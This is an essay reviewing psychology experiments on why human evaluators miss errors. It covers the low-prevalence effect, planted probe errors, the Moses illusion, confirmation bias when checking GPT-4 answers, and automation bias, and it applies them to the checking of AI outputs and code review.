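*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of people's performance when targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) and when they appeared about half the time. Rarity raised the criterion, the amount of evidence people needed before saying a target was there, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. It had no reliable effect on sensitivity (0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

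The size of the shift in criterion is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which often happens when researchers are less likely to publish weak results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. But according to the analysis, almost any future study should find a shift in the same direction. Professionals showed the shift as much as novices did.

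Some shift makes sense, because an evaluator should require stronger evidence before flagging an error when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 1%, she should keep the standard she would use at 50% only if missing an error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of a fault in medical software, but it is unlikely for a clumsy sentence in an email.

What looks like a higher criterion can also be the result of a shorter search, as it was for the grader who approved half the outputs unread. Eye tracking can help separate the two. Earlier work found that people make fewer eye movements when targets are rare, and more often fail to look at the target at all. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for a rare letter T or O among 24 letters. The students missed 32% of the targets.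 They never looked at 18% of the targets, which leaves about 14% that they looked at and still missed.

A little under half of those misses resembled the radiologists' failure to see the gorilla, although here people were looking for the thing they missed. Making an evaluator read every line would have prevented only the other misses.

Feedback makes the shift in criterion larger. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback is "correct, nothing there", which keeps reminding people how rare the targets are. In some tasks, including one where people watched for road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback.

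Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rarer. In sorting experiments, they began to include items they had previously left out. The visual search experiments have not reliably shown this.

Labelers often get no immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect in their work. Some labelers may even start to flag trivial faults as models improve. A developer gets more feedback because she sees whether the code runs. After weeks of seeing nearly all of it run, she may be in much the same position as the people who were repeatedly told that nothing was there.

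### Planted errors

Becker and colleagues tested a remedy similar to one used at airports, where software sometimes inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. Students searched a screen for rare letters. The researchers mixed the real trials with 50 "probe" trials that always contained a target and were usually followed by feedback.

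In the last of the four experiments, the probes raised the share of real targets students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. The probes worked even without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common. Students who received feedback found more targets overall, but their gain from the probes was not reliably larger than that of students without feedback.

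The benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When every probe contained a T, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that students did not inspect more letters in the blocks with probes, but they looked first at letters that resembled the common probe target, which may explain the difference. Becker and colleagues chose shapes that were as different as possible, and a varied set of planted errors might help with a broader category. An earlier experiment with images of guns and knives found a benefit even when the planted weapons were not identical to the real ones.

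A company could plant errors in some sound AI outputs, for instance by changing a figure, removing a "not" or inventing a reference. If it planted only wrong figures, its evaluators might learn to check the numbers and pay less attention to the references. It would also have to record the planted errors and make sure none reaches a customer.

The larger drawback is the extra reading time. In the final letter experiment, probes made up a quarter of the trials in the block that contained them. If 1% of 1,000 outputs contain an error, raising the rate to 10% takes 100 additional flawed outputs. If this reduced the miss rate from 30% to 16%, as the 2005 figures suggest, the evaluator would catch 8.4 of the ten real errors on average instead of 7. Each additional error caught would take about 70 extra readings. The extra reading might be worthwhile for medical advice, but hardly for product descriptions.

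Planting errors also lets a company measure an evaluator's miss rate, which it can't do with ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors there were. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points, but only for errors like the ones it planted.

### Feedback, appeals and pay

In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) tried to change people's motivation. They trained students to find cancers in mammograms and gave them 500 images, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block of trials, some students read invented figures saying that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing around 40%. These students missed fewer cancers than a control group but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with cancer from those without did not change.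 Falsely telling people that they were making too many errors of both kinds increased false alarms without reducing misses.

Appeals to conscience reduced misses in some cases. Signing a pledge to search carefully helped in a letter search but not in the mammogram task. Students who read a passage about how missed diagnoses harm patients missed fewer cancers than students who read a neutral one, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, and each person did a single session, so it is unclear whether such a message would still work after many days of grading.

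A company's instructions to evaluators could easily include a short explanation of what happens when an error gets through. Giving evaluators invented miss rates is harder to justify, because they would reject more good outputs and, if they discovered the deception, would have reason to distrust any later feedback. A company that plants errors can tell evaluators their real miss rates instead.

Offering larger rewards for finding rare targets also helps, though not consistently. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for several possible targets that appeared at different rates. People missed fewer of the rare ones when these earned the highest reward, but the low-prevalence effect did not disappear. Some earlier studies the paper cites found that rewards restored the detection of rare targets, and others did not.

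A bonus for every reported error would encourage evaluators to report doubtful ones, so a company would need to check the reports or deduct pay for false alarms. It would also need to know the right answer before it could pay, and finding that out is expensive unless it planted the error itself.

Several more obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. The effect did disappear when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. But it came back when researchers then asked whether that item really was a target. Asking an evaluator to name the weakest claim in every output might therefore direct her attention to the right place, but she would still have to decide whether the claim was wrong. Having a second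 person check every claim she named would add a check for each output.

### More code and fewer comments

The volume of AI output is growing, and the best records of how people are coping with it come from programming. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. If the change later proves faulty, someone can revert (undo) it.

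*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled, and automated review replaced part of the human review. But the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. At April 2026 usage levels, reverts per developer were 1.4 times their former level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

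This is evidence against the simplest prediction, that overloaded reviewers would approve a lot of code so bad that colleagues would have to remove it. It is weaker evidence on whether they overlook more of the errors in front of them. The share of all changes that get through with a flaw depends on both how many changes are flawed and how many of those the reviewers miss. About 1.6% get through with a flaw if 10% are flawed and reviewers miss 16% of them, or if 5.3% are flawed and reviewers miss 30%. The revert rate could therefore stay steady even if reviewers became much worse at catching errors.

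Reverts are also a crude measure of quality, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They leave out faults that nobody has found yet, faults that developers fix without undoing the whole change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. Developers may have used AI for safer changes. Automated review was also taking over some of the checking, so we cannot credit the steady revert rate to human reviewers alone.

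Other records also suggest that people are examining code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests that used AI were less likely than others to receive a human review, by a median of about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for code written with AI and to 46% for other code. Fewer comments could mean less attention, but also fewer faults or longer code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

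Some evidence points in the other direction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Both patterns could be true if reviewers approve more AI code without reading it but spend longer on the code they do read.

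## What do proofreading experiments show about errors in text?

Many writers believe they can't proofread their own work because they see what they meant to write. If so, anyone who knows a text too well may evaluate it poorly, including a researcher who has gone through five drafts of a report with an AI model. Psychologists can test this belief by giving people texts with known errors and counting the errors they miss.

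### Checking your own writing

Familiarity with a text seems, by itself, to help people find errors in it. Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, found that people who already knew a passage were better at spotting errors when they read it again. The following year, Levy and Begin removed a possible flaw from the design and found that people caught errors faster and more accurately in familiar texts. They concluded that these readers processed the text more efficiently, without skipping over its letters or meaning. Readers who already know what a passage is about have more attention left for the words.

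Writing a text may create a different kind of familiarity. In a 1993 experiment, students spent half an hour writing an essay about student life and proofread it 20 minutes later for errors such as "The best part of student like is socializing". They caught 20% fewer errors than students who proofread somebody else's essay after reading a clean copy. They also did worse than students who had never seen the essay. But each group had only about ten people, so a few careless writers could have produced the gap. After a second experiment, with two weeks between writing and proofreading, the researchers attributed the writers' difficulty to extreme familiarity rather than to authorship itself.

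Later results conflict. In a 2005 experiment, people who had typed out a passage word for word then proofread it faster and more accurately, while people who had written an essay based on it only became faster. A 2009 study found that authors were better at finding errors in their own writing when somebody else had made those errors, apparently because a strange word stands out in a text one knows well. Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland, in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool*, asked 36 people to search for a particular letter in their own essay and in a stranger's. Participants missed the letter less often in their own essay. Searching for a letter isn't proofreading, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that authors barely look at the words on the page.

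Two eye-tracking experiments from 2022 also failed to settle whether authors catch more or fewer errors in their own writing than other readers do. In the first, authors caught 88.6% of the errors and other readers 83.3% (p = .059). In the second, students studied their own essays to become more familiar with them, and authors caught fewer errors than others (82.8% versus 88.8%, p = .051). Both results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .05). Ranges calculated from the p-values show that the first result is compatible with an advantage for authors of zero to about 11 percentage points, and the second with a disadvantage of zero to about 12.

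The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps extra study turns an advantage into a handicap, as the 1993 explanation would predict. But these were separate experiments, and another difference between them could be responsible. The second experiment also can't separate the effect of writing a text from that of studying it.

In the eye-tracking data, students who spent longer on the text and made more fixations (brief pauses in which the eye takes in a word) caught more errors. Students with better general reasoning ability also caught more, but reading comprehension, working memory and processing speed did not predict performance. The students chose how long to take, so careful people may both read more slowly and find more errors. Forcing people to wait did not help in the visual searches for rare targets, which suggests that extra time helps only if the evaluator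 spends it reading.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether hope makes people overlook errors, because an author has no reason to protect an error that a researcher inserted into her essay. She may also miss her own mistakes because she doesn't know they are mistakes, and inserted errors cannot reveal this. If she believes that "definately" is the correct spelling, she will not find it however often she rereads, so it isn't an obvious error for her.

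Someone working with an AI model has no reason to disqualify an evaluator for having read an earlier draft, and having read it may even help her. It is still unknown whether having written part of the text makes her worse at finding errors.

### Wrong words and small words

The kind of error affects whether readers notice it more consistently than who wrote the text does. In the 2022 experiments, students missed more wrong words, such as "form" for "from", than misspellings that produce no real word. They also missed more errors in function words, such as "the", "to" and "of", than in content words, such as nouns and verbs.

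Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*, begin with a paragraph of Hemingway in which they have repeated a "the", dropped a "to" and swapped "help" and "him". They expect many skilled readers to miss at least one of these errors. In French experiments that they review, people judged as quickly as they could whether five-word sentences were grammatical. They misjudged 12% to 16% of sentences like "The white was cat big", in which two neighbouring words had been swapped, but only about 3% of correct sentences and of ungrammatical sentences that no swap could repair.

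Eye tracking shows that skilled readers look directly at most words, and when they skip one, they have usually already processed it from the corner of the eye. These mistakes therefore don't come from skipping most of the text. Mind-wandering explains some misses, but readers overlook small words even when they see one sentence at a time and their only task is to find errors.

One explanation is that readers work out what the writer probably meant. Gibson and colleagues, whose theory Huang and Staub discuss, treat reading as a problem of recovering a message from a noisy signal:

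P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

Readers will mentally replace a sentence with another one if the other is a likely thing to say and a small slip would turn it into the sentence on the page. Many people take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle, because that is a likely thing to say and writers often drop a "to". They are less likely to correct "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", since few writers would add a "to" by accident. People also tend to read "The ball fell from the floor to the table" as saying that the ball fell from the table to the floor. They make fewer such corrections when an experiment contains many implausible sentences.

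If readers first saw an error and then repaired it, their eyes should hesitate. Huang and Staub found that when readers missed an error, their eye movements generally showed no sign of it. Either readers repair the error before their eyes can react, or they never take it in. Another experiment also casts doubt on the idea that readers repair errors. After "Because my socks had holes, I bought a new", the word "pair" is far more predictable than "pack", yet readers were about as likely to notice the swapped words in "a pair new" as in "a pack new".

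Whichever explanation is right, this makes missed errors harder to study. An eye tracker can show that an evaluator looked at an incorrect word, but her gaze may be the same as if the word had been correct. Asking her what seemed wrong would not help either if she noticed nothing wrong.

Mentally correcting a sentence is usually harmless, since the reader ends up with what the writer meant. It is dangerous when the text says something false. If a summary states that the death rate fell "from 12% to 30%", a reader may accept that it fell and move on, although the figures show that it rose.

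### Stopping after the first error

Finding one error can make people miss the next. Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that after finding one abnormality, they looked less carefully for a second, and they called this satisfaction of search. Gloskey (2018), in *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors*, tested it with misspelled words in lists, some arranged in a line and some scattered across the screen. People who found an easy typo first searched less thoroughly and were more likely to miss a harder one, regardless of how the words were arranged.

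A 2021 article by the same group found the same pattern. The researchers considered two explanations: finding a typo might use up mental resources needed to find the next one, or it might make readers feel that their job is done. Eye movements favoured the second explanation, because after finding one typo people sped up, looked at the next typo for less time and went back to it less often. However, the participants were reading lists of unconnected words, and readers of continuous text have other reasons to keep going.

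An evaluator who only has to accept or reject an output can safely stop at the first serious error, because one is enough to reject it. Stopping early matters when she corrects the output and then approves it. She might fix a broken heading on the first page and feel that she has done her checking, while a wrong dosage remains on the third. A second pass after the last correction would be a simple precaution, although none of these experiments tested one.

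### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

Errors of meaning can be at least as hard to notice as errors of form, such as misspellings and missing words. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people usually answer "two", even when they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be impossible to answer as worded, but people still answered 52.3% of the false questions as though nothing were wrong (described in Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*). When the researchers turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked whether each was true, the share fell to 26.5%. The illusion disappeared when the wrong name was Nixon, who has nothing to do with the Bible.

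Speckmann and Unkelbach tested several other explanations. They gave 200 people online a list of possible answers that included "This question can't be answered in this form", so nobody had to answer "two" out of politeness. Half of the questions were false, and people missed 52.6% of those. Excluding questions whose key fact a person did not know lowered the miss rate only from 54% to 52%.

The participants rejected about a third of the false questions and only about 2% of the sound ones. Those averages give a sensitivity of roughly 1.5 and a criterion of roughly 1.2, far above the 0 that would have produced the fewest mistakes. False questions were not rare in the experiment, so the low-prevalence effect can't explain the high criterion within it. Participants may have arrived expecting questions to make sense, since almost every question they meet elsewhere does.

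Paying students for accuracy made little difference. In two further experiments with 613 students, some won 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They missed 39% of the false questions, compared with 45% for students without an incentive. But they didn't correctly reject significantly more of them. The drop in misses came mostly from "don't know" answers, which cost nothing. The students wanted to be right, so a hope that the questions were sound did not cause the misses.

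### Helping people notice Moses

In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) tried to help people notice false questions by having them study the correct facts shortly before the test, in sentences such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark". People still missed 24% of the false questions when the key name was in capitals, compared with 29% when nothing was in capitals. In other experiments, the researchers changed the task or the questions.

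| What the researchers changed | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only had to check the question, not answer it | 37% | 38% | 5% | 11% |
| The suspect word appeared in capitals | 36% | 23% | 4% | 9% |
| The suspect word appeared in capitals (repeat) | 32% | 27% | 4% | 6% |
| The question before it was about something specific to the wrong word | 42% | 30% | 4% | 3% |

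"Before" means the comparison condition without the change. Capitals improved people's sensitivity slightly, but also made them more willing to reject any question. In the last change, people had to answer a question such as "What sea did Moses part?" before the one about the ark, which reminded them of how Moses differs from Noah. Only this change clearly improved sensitivity without making people more suspicious in general.

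Kamas and colleagues explain this by partial matching. People accept a question when enough of it matches what they remember, because an exact match is rare in everyday life. Moses fits well because, like Noah, he is an old man from the Bible with a story about water. People do read his name. In earlier experiments, they spent at least as long on the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it. Printing the name in capitals draws attention to the word as a whole, including everything Moses and Noah have in common, while thinking about the Red Sea draws attention to the difference between them.

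An evaluator could copy the last method by asking a specific question about each important name or figure. If a summary says that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, asking "What else does this enzyme do?" may expose a mix-up better than asking "Is this right?" This would be slow, and nobody has tried it with AI outputs. The experiment with studied facts suggests that the evaluator should also compare each claim directly with a reference document, because reading the document beforehand is not enough.

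Missing an error can also affect what people later believe. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had seen the question with "Moses" later gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time when asked who took the animals on the ark, compared with 2.7% for people who had seen it with "Noah". An evaluator who reads past a false claim may therefore be less able to catch it the next time. Researchers who check people's knowledge only after the test will also wrongly attribute some missed obvious errors to gaps in knowledge.

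People who fall for the Moses illusion seem to sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had people answer quickly while doing a second task, then let them reconsider without time pressure. Even in the hurried first round, those who gave the wrong answer were less confident than people answering questions without an error. Some people also avoided the illusion without time to deliberate. The lower confidence of those who fell for it strengthens the case for asking an evaluator which claim she trusts least.

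### What remains in fluent text

Language models rarely misspell words or repeat a "the". Their errors are more often wrong names, dates, figures or relations between them, written in correct sentences. A model also tends to choose words that fit the context, so a wrong name is likely to be a plausible substitute, like "Moses" for "Noah", rather than an obvious mismatch like "Nixon". The errors in fluent AI text are therefore largely of the kinds that readers miss most. This is an inference from experiments on essays, word lists and trivia questions, none of which used AI outputs.

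Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of misspellings and half of all wrong names. In a draft with eight misspellings and two wrong names, she catches about eight of the ten errors. If a model writes the same draft without the misspellings, she catches one of the two errors. She misses fewer errors, but the ones she misses are now all errors of fact, and her success with the messier draft would have made her overconfident.

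*Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions* (Hsu and Kaiser, 2025) found in three studies that a typo or missing word distracted people from errors of meaning. It found no clear evidence that noticing the typo or missing word made people read more deeply. Text without typos lacks that distraction, so wrong names may be somewhat easier to catch in clean AI text than in a careless human draft.

Making the text harder to read also has a drawback. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz printed the Moses question in a difficult font, and fewer people missed the error. But people also gave fewer correct answers to a question that had no error when it was printed in the same font. They were less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, whether or not it was right.

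## How does expecting a correct answer change the way people check it?

People who overlook the wrong name in the Moses question probably expect questions to make sense. An evaluator of AI outputs may have a more specific expectation, because she knows the model is usually right. She can expect a correct answer without wanting one. A lawyer who checks a model's answer before sending it to a client gains nothing by missing an error, but after a hundred good answers she will probably read the next with less suspicion.

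Some of that is reasonable when errors are rare, but expecting a correct answer can also change which evidence the evaluator looks for and how she interprets it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes.

### The 2-4-6 task

The classic demonstration is Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

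A typical student guessed that the rule was "numbers that go up by two", tried a set such as 8, 10, 12, and heard that it followed Wason's rule. But Wason's rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule.

Numbers that go up by two are always in increasing order, so trying more of them could never expose the mistake. Trying 6, 4, 2 could not expose it either, because that set breaks both rules. A student needed a set that broke her own rule but followed Wason's, such as 1, 2, 10. The six who succeeded tried eight sets on average before they announced a rule, and many of those sets did not fit the ideas they had written down. The 22 who failed tried fewer than four on average, and nearly all of those sets fitted their ideas. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the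 next set they tried fitted it more than half the time. Three students then announced the same rule again in different words.

### When looking for a yes makes sense

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one expects the answer to be yes. Such a test can still prove a belief wrong, because the answer may be no, so people don't always need to try to prove themselves wrong. The chance of a no depends on how the belief relates to the truth.

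Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 outputs and believes that the model makes mistakes when it has to give a date. Of these outputs, 100 contain a date, 100 contain an error, and 60 contain both. If she checks an output with a date, there is a 40% chance that it is correct, which would count against her theory. If she checks one without a date, the chance of finding an error her theory didn't predict is only 40 in 900, or about 4%. Checking outputs with dates is the better test here because errors are rare and her theory predicts about as many as there are.

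Now suppose the model gets every number wrong, including dates, and 300 outputs contain numbers. Every output with a date will contain an error, so her theory will look perfect although it misses two-thirds of the errors. She can discover this only by checking outputs without dates. Wason's task had the same structure, because the rules students thought of were nearly always narrower than his.

*Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later paper, notes that people can solve the task without trying to disprove their rule. For example, a student might think of a second rule, that any increasing numbers will do, and test it with 1, 2, 10. She is still looking for a "yes", but she learns a lot when she gets it.

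An evaluator who believes an output is right tends to check for things that should be true if it is. This works well if a wrong output would usually fail those checks. But if most faulty programs also run without crashing, she learns very little about whether a program is correct by seeing it run.

### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check answers from a model they expect to be right. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban (an artificial language).

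For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They gave a second estimate after reading an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and a third after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. The researchers had told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

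On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they weren't simply copying the model.

Participants had no reason to want the model to be right. In a longer version of the paper, posted the year before, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that the last 39 participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. These participants also drifted towards the model's wrong answers. The researchers changed the instructions when they introduced the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the money made any difference.

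The study also can't show how much of the drift came from expectation, because no group believed that the model was usually wrong. The explanations may have been persuasive in themselves, or people may become surer of any answer after spending 20 minutes on it.

### Finding no contradiction

Participants' written comments suggest that many became more confident because their research had turned up nothing against the model's answer. One who had grown more confident in a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not work out a legal question and sided with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct".

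Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose that research never turns up anything against a right answer, and that it exposes a share *s* of wrong ones. Then, if the search finds nothing,

odds that the answer is right = odds before the search ÷ (1 − *s*)

If a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that an answer is correct start at 3 to 1. If the search would expose 90% of wrong answers, finding no error raises the odds to 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If it would expose only 20%, the odds rise to 3.75 to 1, or 79%. A layperson checking a point of surgery on the web is probably closer to the 20% case.

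Some increase in confidence was therefore justified on any one question. But average confidence in the *wrong* answers should still have fallen. With the weaker search, an ideal reasoner would go from 75% to 79% on four wrong answers out of five and drop to zero on the fifth, for an average of 63%. The participants' average rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding no contrary evidence, or failed to recognise it when they saw it. Alternatively, the web may have misled them. The model gave only 12 wrong answers, and if websites supported several of them, even a careful researcher would have become more confident.

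The model's research questions didn't help. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions it suggested for its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. Recchia and colleagues give an example in which participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed in a single word. Two of the model's six suggestions were to check phrases that appeared in both translations, which could not help anyone choose between them. But a participant who looked up those phrases and found that they were correct might easily have felt that this supported the model's answer.

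Before looking anything up, an evaluator could guard against this by asking what she would expect to find if the answer were wrong. If she would expect to find the same thing either way, looking it up won't help her check the answer.

### Do people add anything to the model?

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people each answered four questions on the same subjects. They could question an older model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked but could not search the web. Half also read the model's arguments for *both* answers before they began. The table shows how often people were right in the two experiments.

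| Experiment | Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | The model alone | 75% |
| First | People who questioned the model | 69% |
| First | People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Main | The model alone | 75% |
| Main | People who saw the model's answer and did research | 74% |
| Main | People who also received research questions | 73% |
| Main | People who did research without any AI | 73% |

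The researchers chose the questions so that the model would score exactly 75%. Anyone who copied all its answers would therefore have done at least as well as any group in the table, without catching any errors. When a model is usually right, people's high scores are poor evidence that they are checking its answers.

People in the first experiment who read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer than those who did not. They were also right more often on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, their accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other group's, and their probability estimates were worse, because they placed less trust in a model that was usually right. Debate extends this idea by having two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decide between them.

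Only ten people did the research without any AI, so their average of 73% is imprecise. Their scores also varied much more than those of the 106 main participants. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main group, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong researchers' scores, but ten people are too few to establish that.

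These results seem to conflict with a more hopeful experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or people alone. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors.) One test used factual questions from many academic subjects, and the other used questions about long stories that people had five minutes to read.

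When Recchia and colleagues reviewed the transcripts, they found that people who ended up with the right answer to the factual questions had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. People did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

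That strategy can produce high scores without any checking. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, which gives her 55% on average. A model answers 60% of all the questions correctly, and also 60% of the ones she doesn't know. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on the rest, she will score 76%. Once the model correctly answers every question she knows, she will score no higher than the model alone.

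The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers didn't find this pattern for the questions about stories, where participants rarely knew the answer already, so participants must have gained from the model in some other way on those questions.

The main experiment has limits. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes and different ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants could reject the model's answer only by accepting the other, whereas a real evaluator can say that something looks wrong without knowing what is right. The participants were also mostly laypeople, to whom many of the model's errors would not have been obvious even if someone had pointed to the faulty sentence. The experiment is therefore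 better evidence of how expectation affects research on an unfamiliar subject than of why experts overlook plain mistakes in their own field.

### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output while giving too little weight to signs that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether AI models rely too much on other software, summarises the research on people. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an evaluator approves a false claim in a summary. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an evaluator overlooks a bug because an automated reviewer found nothing.

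Wrong advice can have a large effect even on specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm, because right suggestions probably raised the higher figures above what the radiologists would have scored alone.

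Researchers can avoid that problem by recording what each person thinks without the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again, this time with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

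In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right at first followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. The AI did more harm than good by this measure, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. If an expert first says 20% and the AI says 40%, the weighted average is about 29%, which puts the sample over the decision threshold. The expert then changes her decision without fully adopting the AI's estimate. This isn't clearly a mistake in reasoning, because averaging two independent estimates is often sensible.

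The 7% figure could be too high or too low as a measure of automation bias. Tumour cell estimates vary a good deal, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without any AI, and Rosbach and colleagues had no group that judged the images twice without it. But the 560 judgments also include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the AI could not have led the expert astray. The rate among the remaining judgments must be higher than 7%.

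Time pressure made the errors larger but not more common. Experts followed the AI to the wrong side in 19 of 280 judgments both with and without a ten-second countdown. But those estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### Cadets and civilians

Training might reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

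On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the public's higher rate need not reflect a bias.

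The paper also reports that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in about 45% of trials. This number is probably misleading, because the cadets' results cover 516 trials, about the number expected if the researchers had included every easier picture with AI advice. If so, many of the "rejections" must be cases in which the advice agreed with a cadet's already correct answer, so she had nothing to change.

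The researchers varied what people believed about the adviser by describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from the tested advisers and 4.6% from the others. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. The descriptions had no clear effect on the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

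### Do people adjust when they see errors?

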